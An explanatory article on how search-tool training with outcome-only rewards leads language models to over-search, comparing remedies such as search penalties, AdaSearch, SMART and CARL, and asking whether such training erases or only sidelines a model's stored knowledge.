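# Training that makes language models depend on external sources instead of their own knowledge

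## What is the difference between knowing a fact and looking it up?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, appending it and repeating. Its picks depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the text of an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then makes the model usable, either through worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or through reward for good results (reinforcement learning).

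A language model can get a fact from its weights or from its context. The weights hold traces of the pretraining text, and the facts the model can produce from them alone are its parametric knowledge. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, and retrieval adds text to it from outside the model. Some training leaves a model with source dependence, a tendency to need outside text. The model's stored knowledge may be weaker, the model may use that knowledge less readily, or a source may override it more easily.

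### One question, two routes

A language model can answer "In what year was Einstein born?" without looking it up because the year appears in its pretraining data, in biographies, encyclopaedia entries and quiz pages. Each time it appears, training adjusts the model's weights slightly so that "1879" becomes a more probable continuation of text about Einstein's birth. When a user later asks the question, the model uses those weights to compute that "1879" is the most probable answer. It doesn't consult a document, and nothing in its output shows which documents the year came from.

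In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task of answering questions without outside sources "closed-book question answering", after exams in which students may bring no notes. In their example, Google's T5 model learned in pretraining to fill gaps in sentences such as one giving Franklin Roosevelt's birth as January 1882. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, it had to produce the date from its weights.

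To look a fact up, the model writes a query. A prompt in *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), which trains small models to search, uses nearly the same case as an example: "When is the birthday of Albert Einstein?" In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model puts its query between two markers. The surrounding software detects the closing marker, pauses the model, runs the search and pastes the top results into the context. The model then resumes with a passage that contains the year. It may search again or give its answer, up to a fixed number of actions.

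Between query and passage stand two things that are easy to confuse. The corpus is the body of documents that a search could return. The index is the searchable catalogue of that corpus, together with the ranking that decides what comes back. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the English Wikipedia of December 2018 as their corpus and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a list of numbers, a vector, and a second network did the same for the question. The index returned the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector, usually five or ten of them. If x is the question, z a passage and y an answer, the system computes

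p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the returned passages. The first factor is the retriever's estimate that the passage is relevant; the second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading it. A passage that the index ranks too low contributes nothing, however good it is.

A model that looks up a fact still relies on its weights to write the query and read the result, and sometimes for the fact itself. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

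### Three things that training can change

Training can change what a model stores, how readily it answers without looking anything up, and how much weight it gives a source that contradicts what it has stored. These can change independently, so each needs its own test.

The obvious test of storage is a closed-book score, but a wrong answer there has more than one explanation. The marking may be at fault. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that the automatic marking had rejected and found only 62% of them truly wrong; the rest were differently worded, missing from the answer key, or replies to questions that no one could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. Or the model may hold the fact and fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to tell that case from real absence. For Einstein,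 it would show the model a biography up to the point just before the year and see whether the model supplies it. The researchers sample eight responses to each prompt and compute

g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

A fact counts as encoded if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two such prompts, which imitate the pretraining setting. It counts as known only if g exceeds 0.5 on all four further plain questions, two of which reverse the fact ("Who was born in ...?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning before the answer. Wikipedia is a favoured source of pretraining text, so the first figure probably overstates how many facts the models encode in general. The gap between the two figures is more useful, because it shows that a closed-book score is a lower bound on what a model stores.

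How often a model uses an available search tool indicates how ready it is to answer unaided, and this readiness can change a lot while the model's stored knowledge stays the same. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that starts a tool call by producing a special marker. Under ordinary decoding, it does so only when the marker is the most probable next token, and on one set of factual statements to complete, it called a tool for 40.3% of them. When the researchers let it start a call whenever the marker was among the ten most probable tokens, the rate rose to 98.1%, with the same weights. With tools switched off, the model scored 34.9 on that set, against 33.2 for a model fine-tuned on the same texts without tool calls, so learning to call tools had not removed these facts from the model.

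A raw call rate does not separate useful searches from wasted ones. Under ordinary decoding, the Toolformer model chose fairly well when to use a tool. It scored 44.3 on the statements it completed without one, well above the 34.9 it averaged with tools off, so it tended to call a tool where its own knowledge was poor. Under the looser rule, that selectivity disappeared. A better measure compares the searches a model makes with the searches it needs to reach a correct answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.620 searches made per question and 0.364 needed, an excess of about 70%. This comparison takes a lot of computation because the model must be run several times on every question to find the number needed. From here on, over-searching means searching when the model could have answered correctly unaided or when no result could have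 helped.

Suppose the search returns a page giving Einstein's birth year as 1878. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the context gives one answer and the model's weights give another. To measure how strongly the source influences the model, a tester plants false content in the tool's results and counts how often the model repeats it. This is the adoption rate. It includes cases where the model doesn't know the year and so has little reason to doubt the page. The override rate excludes these cases by measuring adoption only on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

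An early experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows why the distinction is needed. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and ran one model with a Wikipedia index from each date. With the matching index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it named 12% and 4%. The answers followed the index, but the test did not first establish which leaders the model could name unaided. It therefore cannot show how often a page overrode what the model knew and how often it supplied a name the model didn't know.

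A low override rate isn't always good, because the page may be newer than the model's weights, in which case the model should accept it. *From Search to Decision*, a survey by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), treats deciding to search and revising beliefs afterwards as separate capabilities. It says the aim of the second is to revise selectively, not to accept whatever the search returns. For example, one model might have 1879 stored, search anyway and then reject a page that wrongly says 1878. Another might answer from memory whenever it is allowed to, but still repeat 1878 when someone pastes that page into its context.

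*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing systems by asking each model the same questions under three conditions: weights only, offline retrieval and online retrieval. Otherwise, a change in the contents of the index can look like a change in the model.

### Why developers want models to look things up

One reason is room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold by training small ones on random strings, where there is no pattern to learn and memorising is the only way to predict better. Each string had 64 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The researchers worked out how many bits a trained model still needed in order to reconstruct the strings, and counted the saving as memorised. As they added strings the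 total climbed and then stopped at a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- 1.4 billion × 3.6 bits = 5.04 billion bits
- 5.04 billion bits ÷ 8 = 630 million bytes, or 630 megabytes

The same model takes up 2.8 gigabytes on disk at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

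The 630 megabytes is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It comes from measurements on models with at most 20 million parameters, using random strings rather than facts. The measurement is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store information. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, which would make the estimate 350 megabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested another family of models on random data and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, or roughly 140 megabytes.

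Even the middle figure leaves room for many facts. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But the 2-bit figure depends on each fact appearing about a thousand times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need around a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, in 100 passes. Storage limits therefore matter most for small models and for facts that appear in few documents.

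Retrieval reduces the need to store facts in a larger model. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reached 40.4% on Natural Questions with a 330-million-parameter model that read retrieved passages, while a closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters reached 34.5%. *NanoKnow* (2026) finds the same pattern within one family of models, with larger versions answering more from memory and improving proportionally less when given text.

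Large models also struggle with rare facts, but more because they fail to recall them than because they fail to store them. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not readily produce, so looking facts up is not the only remedy.

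Facts also change, but a model's weights stay fixed after training. Roberts and colleagues inspected answers from T5 that had been marked wrong. In one, T5 named James Brokenshire as secretary of state for Northern Ireland, while the answer key had his successor, Karen Bradley. Correcting the weights takes further training, which might not teach the model that particular fact. Editing a page is enough to correct a corpus, and Lewis and colleagues updated dozens of such facts at once by swapping the index.

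The last reason is that people can check a source. Guu and colleagues argued that users need to see where an answer comes from before they can trust it, and a model's weights don't record this. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged the same problem with their own closed-book model, which produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. People can at least read a retrieved passage, although Lewis and colleagues cautioned that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual.

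The drawback of looking facts up is that the system must keep an index and search it for each question. For that reason, some researchers now try to make models rely less on lookup. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains an added memory on previously retrieved text so that the model can reuse the material without another search.

### From REALM to reinforcement learning

REALM, in February 2020, brought retrieval into pretraining by teaching the model to fetch passages that helped it fill gaps in text. In May, Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which joined a ready-made retriever to a ready-made text generator and fine-tuned the two together. Both systems retrieved for every input. In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in *WebGPT* how they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow links and quote.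 They gathered about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly for training, with the rest kept for testing. The model also collected references so that the people comparing answers could check its claims. Toolformer, in 2023, avoided most of this human labour. The model inserted trial tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. From early 2025, researchers shifted to reinforcement learning, partly because good demonstrations are hard to produce in quantity, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes. *ReSearch* (2025) used no worked examples of reasoning, and Search-R1 used an outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

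## Why does training with a search tool lead a model to search for everything?

An outcome-only reward gives credit for a right answer and no penalty for searching. If searching makes a right answer even slightly more likely, training with this reward pushes the model to search, including on questions it could nearly always answer unaided. Search-R1 shows the effect clearly because its reward is simple and later groups have retested it.

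### How Search-R1 trains a model

Jin and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions typically need facts from two documents. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The instructions did not push the model towards searching. It had to reason first, it could call the search engine if it lacked some knowledge, and it could answer directly if it needed nothing more. Jin and colleagues kept the wording neutral on purpose, so that they could observe which habits the training itself produced. Each attempt at a question went as follows:

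1. The model reasons, searches as often as it chooses within the limit on actions, and answers. If it produces neither a query nor an answer in the right format, the software inserts a sentence calling the action incorrect, and the model tries again.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that what the model wrote in better-than-expected attempts becomes more probable, and what it wrote in worse ones less probable.

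The last step skips the retrieved passages, since the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included them, the 7B model's average score over seven question sets dropped from 43.1% to 34.3%. Skipping them also means the model practices finding facts but not storing them, because the training never directly teaches it to reproduce a passage.

What counts as "better than expected" depends on the algorithm. Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, in which a second network learns to predict the reward. They also tried GRPO, which is easier to follow. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage,

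advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model makes five attempts at a hard question. It searches in two and gets them right, and it answers from memory in the other three and gets them wrong. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the searching attempts each get an advantage of +1.22 and the others get −0.82. Everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts becomes more probable, including the decision to search. Now suppose the question is easy and all five attempts are right, some with a search and some without. Every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about whether the searches were needed.

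Training on hard questions therefore makes the model search more, and training on easy ones does not reverse this. When the 7B model was trained, its responses got shorter over roughly the first 100 steps as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because the model was searching more, and its reward rose too. Measured by accuracy, the training worked: the model scored 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for a Qwen2.5 model that was simply given three retrieved passages with each question.

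### The reward calculation

When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, searching earns a higher average reward whenever it makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly from memory and 97% with a search. At one point per correct answer, it earns 95 points per hundred questions from memory and 97 by searching. Searching every time therefore maximizes the reward, even though the model could have answered 95 of the hundred questions correctly without it.

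A cost changes this. If each search costs c, searching earns s − c, so it pays only when s − p exceeds c. In the example the gain is 0.02:

- with c = 0.01, searching earns 0.96 and still beats memory's 0.95
- with c = 0.05, searching earns 0.92 and memory wins

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same condition for tools in general. A call is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a right answer by more than the extra resources it uses, weighted by their importance relative to being right. Outcome-only training gives those resources zero weight, so even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues call the resulting overuse rational.

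Judged on accuracy alone, then, a model that always searches is not making a mistake. But the reward leaves out the drawbacks of searching. Searches cost money, take time, and expose the model to noisy or malicious text, and the queries can leak private data.

A second cause of overuse is that the model can misjudge its own reliability. It can't access the true values of p and s, so it relies on whatever sense of its reliability it has learned. Suppose the true p is 0.95 but the model behaves as though it were 0.60. The apparent gain from searching is then 0.37, so a penalty of 0.05 is too small to prevent the search. Penalizing searches addresses the first cause, and improving the model's estimates addresses the second. Most of the remedies below mainly address one of the two.

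### How many of the searches are needless?

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published 7B Search-R1 model on seven question sets, and the model searched on every question. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, it got 27.6% of the questions right, so at least that share of its searching was unnecessary. With search, it scored 39.4%, about 12 points higher. A different model, trained with the same kind of reward but without a search tool, also scored 27.6%.

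To score such choices, Lin and colleagues defined a search-decision F1. They sort questions into "search needed" and "search not needed", according to whether the model can answer unaided, and treat "search not needed" as the class to detect. Precision is the share of the model's unaided answers that are right. Recall is the share of the questions it could answer unaided on which it really did not search. Then

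F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Search-R1 never skipped a search, so its F1 was zero. The labels depend on what each model knows, so the score allows a fair comparison only between models that share a starting point. It also gives no credit for searches that were needed, and a model that never searches can do surprisingly well. If such a model can answer a quarter of the questions without searching, its precision is 25%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 40%.

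Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, use a simpler measure, the tool overuse rate:

O = α × β.

The overuse rate is α times β, where α is the share of all questions the model can answer unaided and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. For Search-R1 in the test by Lin and colleagues, α is 0.276 and β is 1, so the overuse rate is 27.6%. This measure has a weakness, because it also falls when a model loses knowledge and α shrinks.

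Some copies of Search-R1 answer some questions without searching. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) retrained Search-R1 on its own mixture of questions. The PPO version called the search tool on 82.6% of the questions that the original Qwen2.5 model had answered correctly at least once in five unaided attempts, and the GRPO version did so on 87.5%. The PPO version's search rate kept climbing during training. *SAAS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in factual search, where the outcome reward quickly made searching the default even when the model's own knowledge was enough. It also found that the model kept searching after it had the information it needed.

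### The same pattern in mathematics

Zeng and colleagues followed the rise in tool calls most closely, but they studied mathematics with a Python interpreter rather than factual search. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on mathematics problems with an outcome-only reward, allowing up to 16 rounds of tool calls per problem. On a held-out set of competition problems, the 7B model's average rose from 2.2 calls to 6.8. The researchers also used 1,024 samples to estimate the most calls a correct solution might take, as a generous ceiling on sensible use, and the trained models exceeded it.

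They also checked whether models call tools where they need them. For each problem, they sampled 1,024 answers without tools and used the share that were right to measure how well the model could do unaided. Qwen3-8B, a later open model, averaged 2.2 calls per problem even where more than 90% of its unaided answers were right, but often made none where fewer than 20% were right. So besides making too many calls, the model makes them on the wrong problems.

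Needless tool calls can lower accuracy. On school-level word problems that each model could usually solve unaided, leading commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 93.2% without tools and 86.4% with them. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the researchers used the same eight unaided attempts to pick the easy problems and to score the models without tools, which inflates that score. But this can hardly explain why Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, fell from 88.6% to 39.4%. It seems to have been bad at using the tool.

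Zeng and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to search engines. A model can often work out a sum in text without a calculator, but it cannot work out a missing fact the same way. Cutting tool calls should therefore be safer in mathematics than in factual search, and the results of the remedies are consistent with this.

Outcome-only training is also not the only cause of the habit. Qian and colleagues measured a tool overuse rate of 66.2% on school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B before they trained it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks when simply offered tools. In that study, telling a model to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference. Firmer instructions reduced calls, including useful ones, and accuracy fell most on hard tasks.

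### Putting a price on each search

The most direct remedy is to add the missing cost. Lin and colleagues tried a flat penalty in factual search. A right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer earned 0 however many searches it took. They compared this with several alternatives on the 3B version of Qwen2.5, again averaging over seven question sets:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
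|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flat penalty | 33.2 | 36.1 | 76.8 | 47.3 |
| Decision bonus | 34.1 | 42.0 | 70.3 | 51.3 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 54.0 |

The flat penalty stopped the model from searching for everything, but accuracy fell by almost five points. When the model answered without searching, it was wrong nearly two times in three. It had learned to search less, but not to recognize which questions it could answer without searching. The largest relative drop was on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four linked facts. Accuracy there fell by more than a third, from 16.1% to 9.9%. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, it fell only from 43.9% to 42.2%.

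The reward calculation explains some of this. Suppose a question needs three searches, and the model's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.36 from memory and s = 0.42 with search. Searching earns 0.42 × 0.85 = 0.357 on average, just under the 0.36 from memory, so the penalty favors answering from memory even though searching is more accurate. But such cases should be uncommon. When the model can't answer from memory, p is close to zero and searching still earns much more, since this penalty applies only to right answers.

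GRPO, the algorithm that Lin and colleagues used, probably accounts for more of the damage. If the model searched once in three of the five correct attempts at the earlier easy question, the rewards would be 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 1 and 1. The differences are tiny, but GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the attempts without a search get an advantage of +1.22 and those with one get −0.82. The hard question produced the same advantages, but there the difference was between right and wrong answers. On easy questions, a penalty of 0.05 therefore pushes the model away from searching as strongly as a wrong answer would, and this can also make it search less on questions where it needs to.

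Zeng and colleagues used the same penalty of 0.05 per call in mathematics with much better results. They started with models that had already been through outcome-only training and trained them further with this balanced reward, sampling 32 attempts per problem. Across three test sets, the 7B model's calls fell by 66.7%, from 5.1 per problem to 1.7, and its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model's calls fell by 60.7% and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. The effect was clearest for the 7B model on school word problems, where calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 and accuracy stayed at 92%, so almost all of the earlier calls had been useless.

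One likely reason the same penalty did so little harm here is that the model could calculate in text. Another is that the training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, normally discards groups in which every attempt is right, and those are the groups in which a small penalty produces a large update.

Some reward schemes are more elaborate than a flat penalty. IKEA, an earlier design that Lin and colleagues retested, adds a bonus to right answers that shrinks with each search, and a smaller bonus to wrong answers if the model searched. In the table it loses less accuracy than the flat penalty, but it still searches on nearly half of the questions it could answer unaided. Lin and colleagues' own design, the decision bonus, rewards the model for searching on questions it could not answer before training and for not searching on the rest. The labels for which questions it can answer go out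 of date as training changes what the model can do. *SAAS* similarly argues that fixed penalties cannot mark a reliable boundary while the model keeps changing.

### Teaching the model what it knows

Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, separates answering from deciding whether to search. In the first stage, the model practises each training question under two sets of instructions, one that permits only its own knowledge and one that allows search. Both use the plain right-or-wrong reward, but the two sets of attempts form separate GRPO groups. Answers from memory are compared only with other answers from memory, so searching is no longer favoured just for being slightly more accurate.

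The second stage teaches the model to decide whether to answer from memory or search. The researchers have the model answer each training question several times from memory. They label the question "yes" (answerable) if at least half the answers are right, and "no" otherwise. The model then learns, again by reward, to reason about whether it knows the answer and to give the matching label. In use, the model makes this decision first, and the software then restarts it with either the memory instructions or the search instructions.

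AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.7 points lower on Llama-3.2-3B. Its choices were also easier to follow. Two other language models judged 500 of its responses and found clear reasoning about what the model knew in 44% and 48% of them, compared with about 7% for Search-R1.

These are useful gains, but the model's self-knowledge remains poor. Its precision was 45.1%, so more than half of its unaided answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly suffered, presumably because searching would have failed on many of those questions too. The labels also depend only on p and ignore s, the other half of the reward calculation. If p is 0.6 and s is 0.9, the label is "yes" and the model loses 30 percentage points of accuracy on that question. If the question has no answer, the label is "no" and the model searches in vain. Raising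 the threshold above one half recovers some accuracy but brings back more searching. Lin and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well larger models learn this decision.

Zeng and colleagues instead used preference training to teach a model about its own abilities. They sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem in a school mathematics training set, then paired solutions to the same problem, one with at most one tool call and one with many. Training made the solution with fewer calls more probable relative to the other. Because the model itself produced the solutions with fewer calls, the pairs reflect what that model can do.

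Tool calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which had already been through reward training with tools, and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by 3 points in ReTool-32B and 1 point in Qwen3-8B. The paper's abstract reports the 82.8% figure, but the 22.7% figure may be the better guide for a model that has not already been trained into heavy tool use.

SMART trains models on worked examples instead of rewards or preferences. Qian and colleagues built over 3,000 questions that mix parts models find easy with parts they find hard, such as a stable fact and one that changes every few months. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool, and briefly justified each choice. After fine-tuning, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters used tools 24% less on average, and their performance rose by 37% relative to the best alternative. For questions about recent facts, they made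 almost exactly one search per question, which is about right.

The overuse rate results are more mixed. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8%. On the harder MATH problems, it fell only from 35.6% to 35.2%. The model made less than half as many calls per problem there, but it still used a tool on nearly as many problems that it could have solved unaided. One explanation is that GPT-4o, helped by the source data, decided which steps in the training examples needed a tool. The examples therefore reflect what is hard for language models in general, which may differ from what is hard for a particular 8B model. Qian and colleagues also found that large models, including GPT-4o, sometimes failed to call a tool they needed.

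### Giving each search its own credit

Search-R1 gives one reward for a whole attempt, which may include a good search, a useless one and a careless reading of the results. If the final answer is right, training tends to make all three more likely. Several groups have tried to assign credit to smaller parts of an attempt.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the reward doesn't encourage extra ones. But the judge is given only the question and the call, so it can assess whether a competent model would need the tool, not whether the model being trained does. *TACO* (2026) avoids a judge by collecting the model's answers just before and just after a call. The call gets positive credit if it turns a wrong answer into a right one,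 and negative credit if it does the reverse.

Kumar and colleagues developed the idea furthest in a method called CARL. They divide an attempt at the points where a tool call begins and ends. The model first writes the call, then summarises what came back, then either makes another call or answers. A critic, which is a small network on top of the model, estimates at each of these points the probability V that the final answer will be right. The credit for a segment is the change in that estimate:

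credit = V(after) − V(before),

and for the last segment it is the actual reward, 1 or 0, minus the last estimate. Suppose V is 0.30 at the start, 0.80 after a good search and 0.40 after a summary that drops the key fact, and the answer then happens to be right. The search gets +0.50, the summary −0.40 and the answer +0.60. These add up to 0.70, which is the reward of 1 minus the initial 0.30, so the method only redistributes the total. With a single right-or-wrong reward for the whole attempt, the careless summary could not have received negative credit, because the attempt succeeded.

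On an easy question, V starts high and a search barely changes it. With p = 0.95 and s = 0.97, the search receives about 0.02 in credit, which is small but still positive because CARL doesn't penalize searching. CARL therefore has to discourage unnecessary searches through accurate credit, including negative credit when a search returns distracting text.

CARL's tool use varied with how reliably the original 7B model knew the answer, while the retrained Search-R1's hardly did. On questions the original model could sometimes answer unaided, CARL called tools 38.6% of the time and answered 87.0% correctly, against 82.6% and 77.2% for Search-R1. On questions beyond the original model's knowledge, CARL still called tools 97.8% of the time. In a separate check, Kumar and colleagues tightened the definition of a known question from one right answer in five tries to five. CARL's rate of tool use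 fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, while Search-R1's stayed at 84–85%.

It is harder to tell whether finer credit explains CARL's results, since CARL also differs from Search-R1 in replacing raw search results with a summary. The best evidence comes from a test on the 3B model. Kumar and colleagues spread the final outcome back over all segments, keeping everything else the same, and the average score over five test sets fell from 48.0 to 40.9. However, Huang and colleagues cite a controlled comparison of search-training methods in which plain outcome rewards performed well against more elaborate credit schemes and the coverage of the corpus made a substantial difference. They also point out that these methods learn from the benefit of searches already made. Deciding whether to search requires predicting the value of a search before making it, which remains an open problem.

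Kumar and colleagues also tested whether their models had come to depend on the tools. They made the 7B model search on 200 questions it could answer unaided, and replaced the results with text from an unrelated question. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.5%, so the model could usually still answer from its own knowledge. Without tools, the trained models at both sizes scored within 0.3 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Two of these three tests are multiple choice, which is easier than recalling a fact unprompted, and the comparison did not include Search-R1. The results show that a model can learn to use search without losing general ability, but they don't show that training with a cruder reward is equally harmless.

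## Does the model lose its knowledge or only stop using it?

A model that searches for Einstein's birth year may have lost the year from its weights, or it may still store the year but no longer use it. A user can't tell which is true while search works. If search fails, the right prompt may still get the year from a model that has only stopped using it, but a model that has lost it has to learn it again. A model can also seem to have lost a fact that it never stored, because the fact appeared in training only next to a page that stated it.

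### How to tell loss from disuse

To find out whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped using it, a tester first questions it without a search tool or passages and compares its answers with those it gave before training. If the model now gives fewer correct answers, the tester tries to recover the missing ones by rewording the prompt or by briefly retraining the model on other questions of the same kind. Answers that return after training on different facts must still have been in the weights.

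Removing the search tool but leaving passages in the context would make the test unreliable, because passages can make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) added passages to questions the models had answered correctly without any. A 7B model then missed 51.2% of them with ordinary search results and 41.6% even with ideal ones. The weights had not changed, so they had lost no knowledge, although the paper describes this as retrieval destroying parametric knowledge.

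In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model loses its knowledge during ordinary fine-tuning. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for a copy taken at step 150 and to 96% for one taken at the end of training, so the model still had almost all of the knowledge it seemed to have forgotten.

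Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear from a model's answers and then return. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined, although the model never saw that set again. Early in fine-tuning, learning the new facts shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The differences between the old facts survive, but the shift pushes every answer towards those that are common among the new facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate and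 do lasting damage. When the researchers subtracted the common shift in a model trained on synthetic data, the collapse disappeared, so a single low score isn't enough to tell whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped using it.

No one appears to have published such a recovery experiment on a model trained to search or on one trained with documents in its context. Most of the evidence comes from the first step alone. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Search-R1 searched on every question, even when its own knowledge was enough. This suggests disuse, as do Kumar and colleagues' tests of CARL without tools. QueryLM, the search-pretrained model in *Search From the Start* (2026), initially scored slightly below comparable models on closed-book language tests and roughly matched them after fine-tuning.

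Narrower training can do more damage. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes small models trained to output only four-digit document codes. One of them, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 40.2% to 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, losing more than two-fifths of its margin over guessing. The paper attributes the drop to training on a single objective with no general text. Some of the drop may not be lost knowledge, since a model that has practised only codes may have become worse at answering questions of any kind. Brief retraining on ordinary questions would show how much knowledge was lost.

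Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, trained Qwen3-4B with an outcome-only reward and tracked how it answered individual questions. They took questions it had answered correctly at step 20 with zero, one or two tool calls, and checked them again at step 240. The model now made more tool calls in all three groups, and it got some of the questions wrong after noisy search results. This shows that the model came to use its own knowledge less, but not whether it could still have answered without tools at step 240.

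One remedy has the model attempt each training question both with and without tools. If an attempt without tools succeeds, the model also trains on that attempt as a worked example. Compared with Search-R1, this method reduced tool calls by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.85 points on average over seven question sets. The method depends on the model still being able to answer some questions without tools during search training.

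Search training can also increase the use of stored knowledge. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of questions about images that a model answered correctly without searching, and attributes the rise to better recall. But the share would also rise if the model stopped searching on questions it could already answer, in which case it would be using more of its stored knowledge without having gained any.

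### Why store what is already on the page?

If the answer is already in the training context, a model can reduce its prediction error by learning to copy it, so there is less pressure to store the answer in the weights. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) call it the Information Abundance Paradox that relevant information in the training context can leave a model with less knowledge of its own. They expect this to lead to "context addiction", in which a model does well with useful context and badly when the context is missing or misleading.

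Suppose a model must give the birth years of 1,000 people, and each year is equally likely to be any of 128. Each birth year then takes 7 bits to store, so a model that answers every question correctly from its weights must store 7,000 bits. If every question comes with the person's biography, a model can answer correctly without storing any of those bits.

Uzunoglu and colleagues state this idea in general terms. Let τ be the task, meaning the facts and patterns that produced the data, and let W be the trained weights. The mutual information I(W; τ) measures how much the weights reveal about the task. R_k is the average error of a model that sees a context of size k. For any acceptable error ρ, the parametric information frontier is

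F_k(ρ) = inf I(W; τ), subject to R_k ≤ ρ,

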